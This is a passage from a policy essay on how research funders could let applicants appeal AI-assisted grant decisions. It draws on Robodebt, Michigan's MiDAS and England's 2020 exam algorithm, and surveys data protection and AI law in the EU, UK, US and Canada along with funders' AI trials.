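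Compensation has taken much longer. Under a 2021 settlement, the government agreed to pay A$112 million and not to pursue certain invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. SBS reports that this settlement did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a second settlement, worth another A$475 million. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. People who want their losses assessed individually may wait until mid-2028 or later, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

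The Royal Commission recommended setting up a system to bring important tribunal decisions to departments' attention, and publishing more of the tribunal's social security decisions. A research funder could do something similar at little cost by publishing an anonymous summary of every successful appeal against an AI-assisted decision and stating what, if anything, it changed in the system as a result. Outsiders could then see when several successful appeals in a row had led to no changes, and ask why.

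### MiDAS: most errors were in cases nobody appealed

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) in late 2013. The system looked for discrepancies between claimants' reports and their employers' reports, including in the records of people who had long since stopped claiming. The federal court ruling *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Lawson, 2020) describes what happened next.

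MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days, or 14 if she used paper, the system recorded a finding that she had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when the claimant denied any intention to deceive. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal before MiDAS automatically demanded payment. If she still did not pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

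Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. In May 2015, it found that she had committed fraud. It charged her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. Cahoo said she had not known about the questionnaire or the finding, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Lawson noted that many claimants learned of the findings only after the appeal deadline had passed, and that the notices did not mention that claimants could appeal late for good cause.

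People who handled many claims were among the first to notice a surge in unemployment fraud cases in Michigan. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project, which represents claimants, saw it in 2014 and learned through appeals that a new computer system was causing it. In May 2015 the project's manager, Steve Gray, and H. Luke Shaefer of the University of Michigan warned the US Department of Labor in a memo that the project rarely lost these cases but could represent only a fraction of the people affected. Gerdes (2016) reproduces the memo in *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*.

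The appeal results alone should have alarmed the agency. A state audit found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). But a successful appeal did not help later claimants, and by April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting. One judge held that the agency had denied a claimant due process by never identifying his supposed false statement. Gerdes reports that a state appeals commission reversed the decision, ruling that the judge had exceeded his authority.

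The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later began to review the old ones. Of the first 22,427 cases it reviewed, 20,965 (93%) turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed the agency to review the rest, and a settlement in a federal lawsuit also required a review.

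In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published results for all cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The counts come from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the total number of reversals comes from the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

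| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% (43,928 cases) |

The agency had resolved only 4,955 other cases through appeals. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected about 10% of the wrong findings, and the review the rest. This is close to the 6% in the earlier invented example, though here the claimants often owed thousands of dollars and had a strong reason to appeal if they knew about the decision.

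Having a person involved did not prevent errors either, since nearly half of the investigators' findings were wrong. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases they received may have been different from the start. According to Lawson, staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the computer, and a person who applies a faulty rule will often reach the same faulty result.

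In these figures, a "wrong" decision is a fraud finding that was later reversed. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Some findings were also reversed for lack of proof. In an earlier batch of reversals, 72% involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), staff reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to obtain.

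After the 2017 review, the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a judge approved a $20 million settlement of a class action that claimants had filed in 2015. The judge called it full compensation or better for everyone the lawyers could represent within limits set by the Michigan Supreme Court, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The last plaintiffs in Cahoo's federal lawsuit got nothing from the two agency supervisors they had sued, because an appeals court held that the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Sutton, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

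For future cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email and not to collect money while an appeal was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). A funder could similarly keep paying grants that are already running until it has decided the appeal, so that a chemist who wins after six months still has her assistants.

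### England's exam grades: all the results withdrawn in four days

The British government cancelled England's summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to predict each student's grade in every subject and to rank the students. For larger classes, its statistical model estimated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's past results and the current students' previous attainment, and distributed those grades in rank order. The predicted grades had little effect in these classes, so an outstanding student at a school with poor past results could lose the top grade that her teachers had predicted.

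On 13 August, students received their A-level results, which universities use for admission. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, most by one grade and about 3.5% by two or more.

Members of Parliament had already warned publicly in July that the method might disadvantage some groups, and Scotland had abandoned a similar adjustment two days before the English results came out. Schools could then compare every grade with their own prediction. The claimants in Michigan had no such judgment to compare with the automated decision, and neither does an applicant whose grant proposal no expert has read.

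The planned appeals were too narrow. A student's school had to appeal for her, chiefly on the ground that the exam board had used the wrong data or applied the procedure incorrectly. Schools could also argue that past results were a poor guide to an unusual year group. But a student could not win just by showing that she was better than her grade, even though the model could give her the wrong grade while working exactly as Ofqual intended.

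Ministers tried to widen the appeals at the last minute by promising that students could rely on their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for such appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. On 17 August, after student protests, Ofqual abandoned the model. Every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade. This also applied to GCSEs, the exams usually taken at 16, whose results were due later that week.

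Ofqual could restore everyone's grades in a few days, much faster than a case-by-case review, because it did not try to find out which ones were wrong. This also made the correction less precise. The share of A-levels at grade A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Teachers had evidently been generous, so some of the lowered grades had probably been closer than the teachers' grades to what students would have earned in an exam. Reassessing a whole call, as CRANE promises to do, is slower but could give a better answer because someone has to judge each application.

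Timing also helped the students. Hundreds of thousands of them saw their results on the same morning, with university places at stake, and ministers had to respond within days. Robodebt letters reached people one at a time over several years, and each recipient could easily think the mistake was their own.

### How far the comparison with grants goes

These cases are a poor guide to how often an AI system will make mistakes in grant assessment. An investigator could find the fault in Robodebt by working through the calculation by hand, and could in principle search the records for every debt based on averaged income. Anyone with access to MiDAS's decision rules could also inspect them. A language model's correlated errors can't be traced to a comparable line of code, so they are harder to prove.

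The burden of proof was also different. Michigan had to show that someone had intentionally misled it, so a lack of evidence was enough to overturn a finding, whereas a grant applicant has to persuade the funder that her project is better than others. Judges in Michigan upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they heard, while NSF lets about 95% of the rejections that reach its first appeal stage stand. The gap between these rates does not measure how much more accurate NSF's decisions are, because the two bodies were answering different questions.

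The exam case most resembles a grant competition with a fixed budget. England could raise one student's grade without lowering anyone else's, but university places were limited. The government lifted its cap on student numbers to make room, but some students still had to wait a year for their place.

Cancelled grants fit the comparison better than rejected applications do. Like the people in Michigan, the NEH grantees were entitled to keep what they had unless the government had a lawful reason to take it away. If an agency used software to cancel a thousand grants for the same bad reason, it could reverse all the cancellations at once, as long as it had not spent the money.

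## Who must and who should have the power to reverse a decision

An agency that could reverse a thousand grant cancellations at once may have no legal duty to reconsider any of them. Existing duties come mostly from data protection law and from governments' rules for their own departments. Lawmakers mainly had loans, benefits and jobs in mind, so these duties don't fit refused research grants well.

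### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal information since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards.

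Suppose an AI system in an EU country rejects the chemist's application without anyone reading it. The application is probably her personal data even if the funder removes her name, since the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data. The effect on her is also serious, because the grant would have paid her salary. A professor with a permanent post who lost €10,000 for equipment would have a much weaker claim.

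The funder would struggle to rely on the exceptions. Consent has to be free, and an applicant who must tick a box or give up the chance of a grant has little real choice. Automated triage is hardly necessary for a contract if people used to sort the applications. A funder that wanted to reject applications with no human involvement would be safest relying on a national law that allowed it.

A funder might have an official sign each rejection so that the decision is no longer solely automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. According to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a score is itself an automated decision if the bank gives it a "determining role" in granting credit. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*,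 a commentary by the law firm Bristows, adds that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

By the same reasoning, if a company scores applications and the funder's staff reject everything below 3.5, the score probably counts as the decision. The flags at "la Caixa" probably don't play a determining role, since the two checkers restored 38% of the flagged applications in 2025. A funder whose staff restored 1% would need other evidence of real human involvement.

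A later ruling, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), concerns an Austrian phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The ruling explains that the company behind such a check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help. The ruling doesn't establish that such a minor refusal counts as significant, because an Austrian court had already decided that she was owed an explanation.

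It is hard to explain how a language model actually reached a decision, because its stated reasons may not be the real ones. The funder can't refuse to explain just because the model is a supplier's trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The EU's own funding agencies follow a separate regulation with a nearly identical rule on automated decisions.

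### The UK's replacement rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with new Articles 22A to 22D under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone if they give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks for it, and let her contest the result.

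While the law was still a bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that this removed people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. The old restriction survives mainly for sensitive information, such as health data, but a funder could trigger it by accident. If the chemist mentions cancer treatment to explain a gap in her publications, and the AI system uses that passage, the rejection is based partly on health data. The funder would then need her explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

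CRANE's AI triage took place after the new rules came into force. Nobody read the rejected proposals before the decisions were made, so there was no meaningful human involvement, but it is less clear that the decisions were significant. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists effects to consider, including those on a person's finances, employment opportunities and professional standing. Losing a nine-month project worth up to £50,000 might seriously affect a junior researcher but barely affect a professor. Funders can rarely tell reliably who will be seriously affected, and ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) advises organisations that can't tell to give everyone the safeguards.

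The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets fairly high standards for the person who reviews a decision. The reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's limits, and see both the original data and any new evidence from the applicant. The organisation has one month to respond, or three if the case is complex. One month is quick for a formal appeal, but CRANE allowed only six weeks between its deadline and the results, so the response might have arrived after the panel had met.

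A funder can't meet its duty to provide human intervention through random spot checks, because the affected person has to be able to start the review herself. The ICO also tells organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

All this could change, because the guidance is still a draft. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says final guidance is expected later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful human involvement, which could require a full reading of every application or accept a quick glance.

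### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even when the system only advised a person. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but Article 86 doesn't give them a right to a new decision.

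The EU AI Act probably does not treat AI that allocates ordinary project grants as high-risk, because research funding is not on its list of high-risk uses. The list does include AI that decides who gets into education or training, and AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A system that selects doctoral students or recruits fellows as employees might therefore count as high-risk. The list also covers "essential" public assistance benefits, but a chemistry grant would be hard to classify as one.

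The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so few applicants are likely to benefit much from it before then.

### Government rules in the United States and Canada

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the US Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires federal agencies to give individuals affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, access to education, employment or "other programs". A system can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision.

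The memorandum does not name research grants among the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, so an agency would have to decide whether its tool met the general definition. AI triage that removed half the applicants probably would, but a tool that only suggested reviewers probably would not. Agencies may adapt an existing appeals process, so NSF could extend its reconsideration procedure to AI-assisted rejections. It would have to widen the procedure first, because many proposals that NSF returns without review aren't currently eligible for it.

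None of the memorandum's seven minimum practices requires an agency to tell an applicant that AI was involved. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum had directed agencies to notify people harmed by decisions involving AI. Without notice, the chemist may not realize that she should appeal, even if she has the chance.

The definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If NIH's text analysis tool is only a word search, the memorandum doesn't cover it, however many grants it flags. Small pilot programmes are exempt too, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after explaining in writing why compliance would increase risk or seriously impede the agency's work. The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver. Applicants probably can't enforce any of this in court, because a memorandum of this kind instructs agencies and doesn't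 give the public legal rights.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, also covers systems that only assist an official. Departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision and a refusal must come with a meaningful explanation. The directive probably applies to the three national granting councils, but it only requires departments to offer recourse that already exists. An official told Parliament that there was no appeal process. If that is right, a rejected applicant could get an explanation but could not appeal.

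### When the refusal goes to an institution

Funders usually award grants to universities or companies, which employ the researchers. The GDPR and its UK version protect only living individuals, so a funder could argue that it had refused the employer and made no decision about the researcher.

The researcher would have a good reply, since her CV and ideas were in the application and she is the one who loses her salary. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that judges look at a score's practical effect, which would favour her, but no court appears to have ruled on a grant refusal of this kind.

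A company has far fewer grounds for challenging a decision than an individual does. The Polish company that complained about its failed bid for EU innovation money could not claim that the evaluation of its technology was a decision about a data subject, but it could go to the European Ombudsman, who accepts complaints from companies as well as people.

The US memorandum classes AI as high-impact if it significantly affects an "individual or entity", but mentions only individuals in the requirement to offer a human review. An agency might therefore have to test a system because it affects universities without having to let a university appeal.

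| Rule | In force | Rejection that nobody read | Rejection by a person with AI advice | Refusal addressed to an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since 2018 | Prohibited in principle if it significantly affects a person | Same, if the score plays the determining role | Outside, unless a researcher can show that it was also a decision about her |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Since 5 February 2026 | Usually allowed with four safeguards | Outside, if the person's involvement is meaningful | Same as the GDPR |
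| EU AI Act, Article 86 | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Explanation only; project grants probably outside | Same | Probably outside |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies had one year from April 2025 | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Same, if AI is a principal basis | No duty to offer an appeal |
| Canada's directive | Since 2019 | Existing recourse only | Same | Probably inside |

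A funder can close most of these gaps by stating in its own rules that the lead researcher and the institution may each appeal any rejection in which AI played a part, whoever the letter was addressed to.

### Candidates for the appeal authority

The EU and UK versions of the GDPR largely let the funder choose who reviews a decision, as long as the review is genuine. The ICO has quoted European guidance that the reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". There are at least six candidates for the role.

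| Appeal authority | Independence | Expertise | Access to records | Power to order a remedy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme staff | Low, especially if they chose the system | Strong on rules, uneven on science | Full | Good before the awards, weak afterwards | Days |
| Internal committee | Moderate, because the funder appoints it | Good if it includes researchers and a lawyer | Full, if its rules say so | As much as the funder grants; sometimes only advice | Weeks |
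| Outside scientists | High, apart from rivalry within a field | Best on merit | Only what the funder sends | None unless the funder agrees to be bound | Weeks |
| Ombudsman | High | Strong on procedure, weak on science | Usually able to ask for files | Usually recommends | Months |
| Court | Highest | Strong on law, weak on science | Can compel disclosure | Binding, within its jurisdiction | Months or years |
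| Second AI system | Doubtful if it resembles the first | Needs testing | Whatever the funder supplies | None of its own | Minutes |

Programme staff are well placed to fix a plain mistake of fact. If the system missed a chemist's pilot data on page nine, a programme officer can open the file, find the page and put the application back into the competition the same afternoon. But an officer who recommended the system, or whose workload depends on it, has a reason to find that nothing went wrong. Someone from another programme would be nearly as fast and have less reason to defend the system.

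A standing committee, like the Croatian one, sees many complaints together. But if it can only advise, the funder can overrule it as easily as the DOGE officials overruled McDonald at NEH. The funder should commit in advance to accepting the committee's decision on whether there was an error, even if the funder still decides how to pay for the remedy.

Outside scientists are the best judges of an AI score that seems unreasonable on the merits. But in a small field, the only people qualified to judge an applicant's work may be competing with her for the same money.

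An ombudsman costs the applicant nothing and can look beyond her case, as the European Ombudsman is doing after the Polish company's complaint. But an agency can decline to follow an ombudsman's recommendation, and the competition will probably be over by the time one arrives.

Courts have the strongest powers, as the NEH judgment showed. In another case, the National Law Review reports, a federal appeals court also upheld the reinstatement of research grants that the government had terminated over their perceived connection with DEI. Courts are less useful to someone who never had a grant. A judge who finds a refusal unlawful will normally send it back to the funder for a new decision, and the legal costs could easily exceed the £50,000 that a CRANE applicant hoped to win.

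Speed also affects whether an automated decision is acceptable at all. In AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale accepts automated application of the law in simple or low-stakes cases, such as fishing licences, if people can appeal to a person reasonably close in space and time to the computer's decision. Grants are far more complicated, so if anything the person should be closer. A two-stage appeal at NSF can take 225 days, and an appeal that slow would fail Pasquale's test for a triage rejection.

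It makes sense for the type of error to determine who can reverse a decision. An officer from another programme could correct factual mistakes within a week, and outside scientists could judge disputed scores. Breaches of procedure and suspected discrimination should go to a standing committee, which can demand the data on all applicants. Applicants could still turn to the ombudsman or the courts if the funder refuses to correct its error.

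### The arguments over who should decide

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the US law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued that individual hearings designed for human officials fail when software makes the decision, because neither the claimant nor the hearing officer can see how the software reached it. To fix these hearings, she proposed that systems keep an audit trail, that agencies train hearing officers to recognise automation bias, and that officers who rely on a computer's output explain in detail why. She also thought the benefit of a challenge should include its value to everyone else the same software affects.

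That last argument applies very well to AI triage, because the same fault can affect many rejections. Citron's constitutional argument is weaker for grants. US due process protects things a person already has a claim to, such as a benefit, and an applicant has no such claim to a discretionary award. A researcher has a stronger case if an AI system cancels a grant they already hold. For everyone else, a funder would have to adopt Citron's safeguards voluntarily.

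*Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues similarly that under European law the right to contest a decision is more than the right to human intervention. If a reviewer rereads the chemist's file in private and confirms the rejection in one line, a human has intervened, but nobody has answered her argument about the pilot data. Funders should require the reviewer to respond to the error the applicant names.

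In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green doubts that human oversight works if the whole safeguard depends on a person catching the machine's mistakes. He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead.

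For a research funder, Green's scheme would move the main decision from the appeals committee to its governing board or a parliamentary committee, months before the call opens. CRANE would have had to explain in public why it wanted to reject half the proposals unread, and it might well have dropped the idea. But prior approval doesn't help an applicant whom the system later misjudges, and an institution can approve a bad system, so the scheme is best seen as an addition to appeals. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* proposes testing whether users still notice a model's failures after repeated exposure to it, which would help with both approval and appeals.

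In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) uses the NEH case to argue for a stricter limit. Agencies, he argues, should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate their work, and a model may be unsuitable for a task if checking its output is impractical. He writes mainly about regulations, where an agency can check one long document line by line.

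Applied strictly to triage, his rule would leave little reason to use AI, because an official could validate a rejection with confidence only by getting the full expert review that triage was meant to avoid. Under a looser interpretation, officials could validate the system through random audits and a quick reading of each rejection, as "la Caixa" partly does. That compromise is reasonable for a system that removes the weakest tenth of applications, but harder to defend for one that removes half, because many of those rejections will be too close to judge from a quick reading.

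Some scholars question whether a person should have the last word. Aziz Huq, another US law professor, argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that human decisions are also often biased and hard to explain, and that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" might serve people better. Huq was not writing about grant appeals, but his reasoning supports automated re-review, in which a second AI system checks the first.

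The case for letting a second model reverse decisions is stronger in research funding than it may sound, because the outcome of a human appeal near the funding line depends partly on luck. A second model also costs little enough to run that it could reread every rejection, including those of the many applicants who would never appeal.

The value of a second model depends almost entirely on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. In the earlier invented example, 25 of 500 rejections were wrong. Suppose the second model questions 60% of the wrong rejections and 10% of the right ones, and people then review every questioned case, with the usual 60% chance of recognising an error.

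| Invented figures | Cases that people must review | Wrong rejections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Individual appeals from 10% of applicants | 50 | 1.5 |
| Second model with different mistakes | 62 or 63 | 9 |
| Second model that also misses the 20 cases with a shared fault | 50 or 51 | 1.8 |

If the second model makes different mistakes from the first, it is six times as productive as individual appeals for about a quarter more work. This advantage nearly disappears if it shares the first model's main fault, and the funder becomes falsely confident because the two systems agreed.

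A second system is therefore best used to find cases for people to review. It could restore an application to the competition without human approval, since the worst result is an unnecessary review, but it shouldn't be able to dismiss an appeal. If an applicant says that software misread her work, a rejection by more software doesn't answer her complaint, and under the UK rules she could still ask for a person to review it.

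### Who may stop the whole system

An appeal authority that can only change individual results leaves a faulty system running, as happened with Robodebt, so someone needs the power to suspend the system itself.

A few bodies outside the funder already have that power. European data protection regulators can order an organisation to limit or stop its processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Courts can strike down the policy behind a set of decisions. Both routes are slow, and a regulator that supervises a whole economy is unlikely to treat a grant competition as urgent.

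Under the US memorandum, an agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use of AI that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. The chief AI officer oversees compliance and can also waive the practices, which is a lot of discretion for an official whose duties include promoting AI. Because the duty to discontinue is tied to compliance, it doesn't cover a system that follows every practice but still rejects the wrong people.

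Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that human review at the end of the process comes too late because the important choices lie in the system's design. Among other limits, he wants governments to set thresholds in advance at which a system pauses automatically. He would also require suppliers to show how they implement such limits before they win a contract. A funder could add a contract clause that lets it stop the system during a funding call, without penalty, and obtain the logs.

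The funder needs to calculate the threshold for a pause, or it will be reached constantly or never. In the running example, when 25 of 500 rejections are wrong, an average of 1.5 appeals succeed. Suppose the funder accepts that error rate and pauses the system after five successful appeals. If applicants act independently, this would happen by chance in about 1.5% of rounds. If 100 of the 500 rejections were wrong, it would happen in about 72%. The threshold would therefore rarely cause a false alarm, but it would miss a very bad system more than a quarter of the time. The funder should also pause after a single appeal that reveals a fault likely to affect others, such as an inability to read tables.

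Pausing AI rejections should be easier than resuming them, because a mistaken pause creates some extra reviewing, while people can lose their projects if rejections wrongly continue. The head of the appeals committee could have the power to stop new rejections immediately, pending an investigation, and programme staff should be able to do the same when they notice something odd. The funder's board would decide whether to resume, after hearing from someone who did not choose or build the system.

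A pause must also cover earlier applications. If it covers only new ones, later applicants get a full review that earlier applicants missed, simply because of when somebody found the fault. The funder should hold all rejections from the same round until it knows which ones the fault affected, and delay the awards if it can.

Whoever has the power to switch off a faulty system will be under great pressure to leave it on until the round is over if there is nothing to replace it. At "la Caixa", sending every rejected application to review in 2025 would have added about 12% to the reviewing, which is inconvenient but manageable. A funder that relies on AI to remove half its applications would have twice as many to review if it switched the system off. It needs a fallback before the call opens, such as reserve reviewers, a later award date or staff who can read every application quickly.

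## Testing the correction procedure before the system is used

A funder can test the fallback, the human check, the appeal and the reserve of money for late awards before its AI system affects anyone. Any of these may fail when the funder needs it if it has never been tried. But so far, the trials that funders have described mostly test whether AI would choose the same applications as people did.

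### Funders' trials on past applications

UKRI will run its retrospective trial with the UK Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works. In its announcement, UKRI promises "appropriate controls and safeguards" for AI-assisted assessment but does not mention appeals. UKRI is also in a hurry to cut processing times. Salmon reports that its chief executive told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when he set the target.

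The Innovation Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), a review that makes suggestions for UKRI, found that AI can speed up administrative steps such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but advised against using it for peer review or final funding decisions. The boundary is not entirely clear, because "pre-screening" could mean checking forms or rejecting half the applications.

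UKRI has already given researchers access to past applications. A team from Sheffield, the Open University and Salford set out to test AI in four roles: rejecting weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining other people's reviews, and scoring single criteria such as originality. According to the Open University's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, the team planned to simulate whole panels and publish a blueprint for funders by October 2026. The University of Sheffield's project page, *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, lists the UK and Swedish scoring studies, which both compare models' scores with experts'.

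The models' scores in the UK study agreed only modestly with reviewers' scores. Thelwall and colleagues could not obtain the panels' final scores from UKRI's systems, so they used the marks panellists gave before meeting. The models' scores also fell within a narrow range. In one engineering call, reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 on a six-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 3.5 would reject about one application in seven on the reviewers' marks and almost none on the model's. A funder therefore has to choose a threshold based on the model's own scores and test both the threshold and the model.

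*Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a more elaborate system tested by Stanford Impact Labs, a small US funder. The funder receives more than 70 letters of interest each year, and generalist reviewers shortlist about 15. In the test, several AI agents analysed each proposal. Another agent then compared pairs of proposals in over a thousand matches, and a rating method from chess turned the results into a ranking.

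On more than 200 applications from four years, the system did about as well as the generalist reviewers at spotting the projects that eventually won funding. Ranking a year's pool took two days and cost roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. The system would have shortlisted somewhat different projects, and Stanford Impact Labs suspects this might affect some fields or methods more than others. It hasn't yet worked out whether the differences reflect bias or better judgement, and people still review every proposal.

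The Estonian Research Council is testing AI on projects that experts have already evaluated. Its director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, called this a trial run for an experiment. ERR News reports that the council chose large language models in closed environments because systems developed specifically for Estonia did considerably worse. The council used only projects whose leaders had checked that nobody on their teams objected. It hoped to draw its first conclusions before Christmas.

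Mari Moora, the University of Tartu's vice-rector for research, asked how anyone could challenge the result. The council's letter to researchers also did not say what task AI would perform or how the council would judge the experiment. Moora asked, too, who would be responsible. A human expert answers personally for an assessment, has to declare conflicts of interest, and can lose their reputation. If a rejected applicant starts administrative proceedings, someone has to decide whether there was an error of judgement, and Moora did not see how they could do this with an AI assessment.

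Tõnnisson replied that the trial was meant to examine risks such as discrimination against original ideas, and to show which criteria AI handles badly. The trial may well answer Moora's questions about quality. But comparing scores can't answer the questions about challenge and responsibility, because nobody in the trial challenges anything.

Thelwall and colleagues argue that UKRI now largely delegates funding outcomes to the academics who review applications and sit on panels, and that a larger role for language models would shift responsibility to the funding councils. If so, a council would need people on its own staff who can defend or withdraw a score.

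### What agreement with past decisions leaves out

Suppose a funder received 1,000 applications last year and funded 100 of them. A program that rejected every application would agree with 90% of the funder's decisions. Suppose instead that an AI triage system rejects 500 applications, including 25 that the funder had funded. The funder also rejected 95% of those 500, but the system would have rejected a quarter of the funded projects. UKRI should therefore publish the share of funded projects that the AI would have rejected, as well as any overall rate of agreement.

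Overall agreement can also rise without the system improving. The number of grants UKRI funds halved over seven years while applications rose by more than 80%, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. A change of that size would cut a success rate of 28% to about 8%. The program that rejects everything would then match 92% of decisions, up from 72%.

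Past decisions are also an awkward benchmark because they can hide reviewers' mistakes. At Stanford Impact Labs, a proposal normally had to get past the generalist reviewers before it could win funding. If they wrongly rejected a good proposal, it went unfunded, and an AI system that ranked it highly would have got no credit. The comparison therefore probably favoured the human reviewers, which makes the AI system's result more impressive. The test also could not show how many good proposals both had missed.

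The old decisions may themselves have been unfair. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed in 1997 that reviewers of the 1994 Swedish fellowship applications had scored women lower than equally productive men. A model that agreed perfectly with those reviewers would have reproduced their bias. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores and 0.34 with one another. A second model may therefore be a poor check on the first, since the two may share preferences that the experts don't.

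Hindsight is another problem, because a model released in 2025 may have learned about a 2023 grant from the web pages and papers that came out of it. An agent that searches the literature, as Stanford's system did, might also find those papers. The secure environment in the UK study prevented searches but could not remove what the models had already learned. A funder can reduce the risk by blocking access to anything published after the application deadline, or by using recent applications whose results are not yet public.

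Better design can fix most of these weaknesses, but a retrospective trial still can't test appeals, because nobody in it receives a rejection letter, decides whether to complain, reopens a file or looks for money. A funder needs other tests to learn whether applicants would appeal and whether sound appeals would succeed.

| Test | What it can show | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective trial | Whether AI's choices match past decisions | Several funders |
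| Shadow run | How the AI system and its checkers handle live applications | "la Caixa" in 2022 |
| Seeded errors | Whether checkers notice known mistakes | Journal reviewing and airport security; only proposed here for grant triage |
| Mock appeals | Whether the appeal authority recognises an error and acts in time | Only proposed here |
| Reversal rehearsal | Whether the funder can undo a whole round and pay for it | Only proposed here |

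### Shadow runs that include the rejection letter

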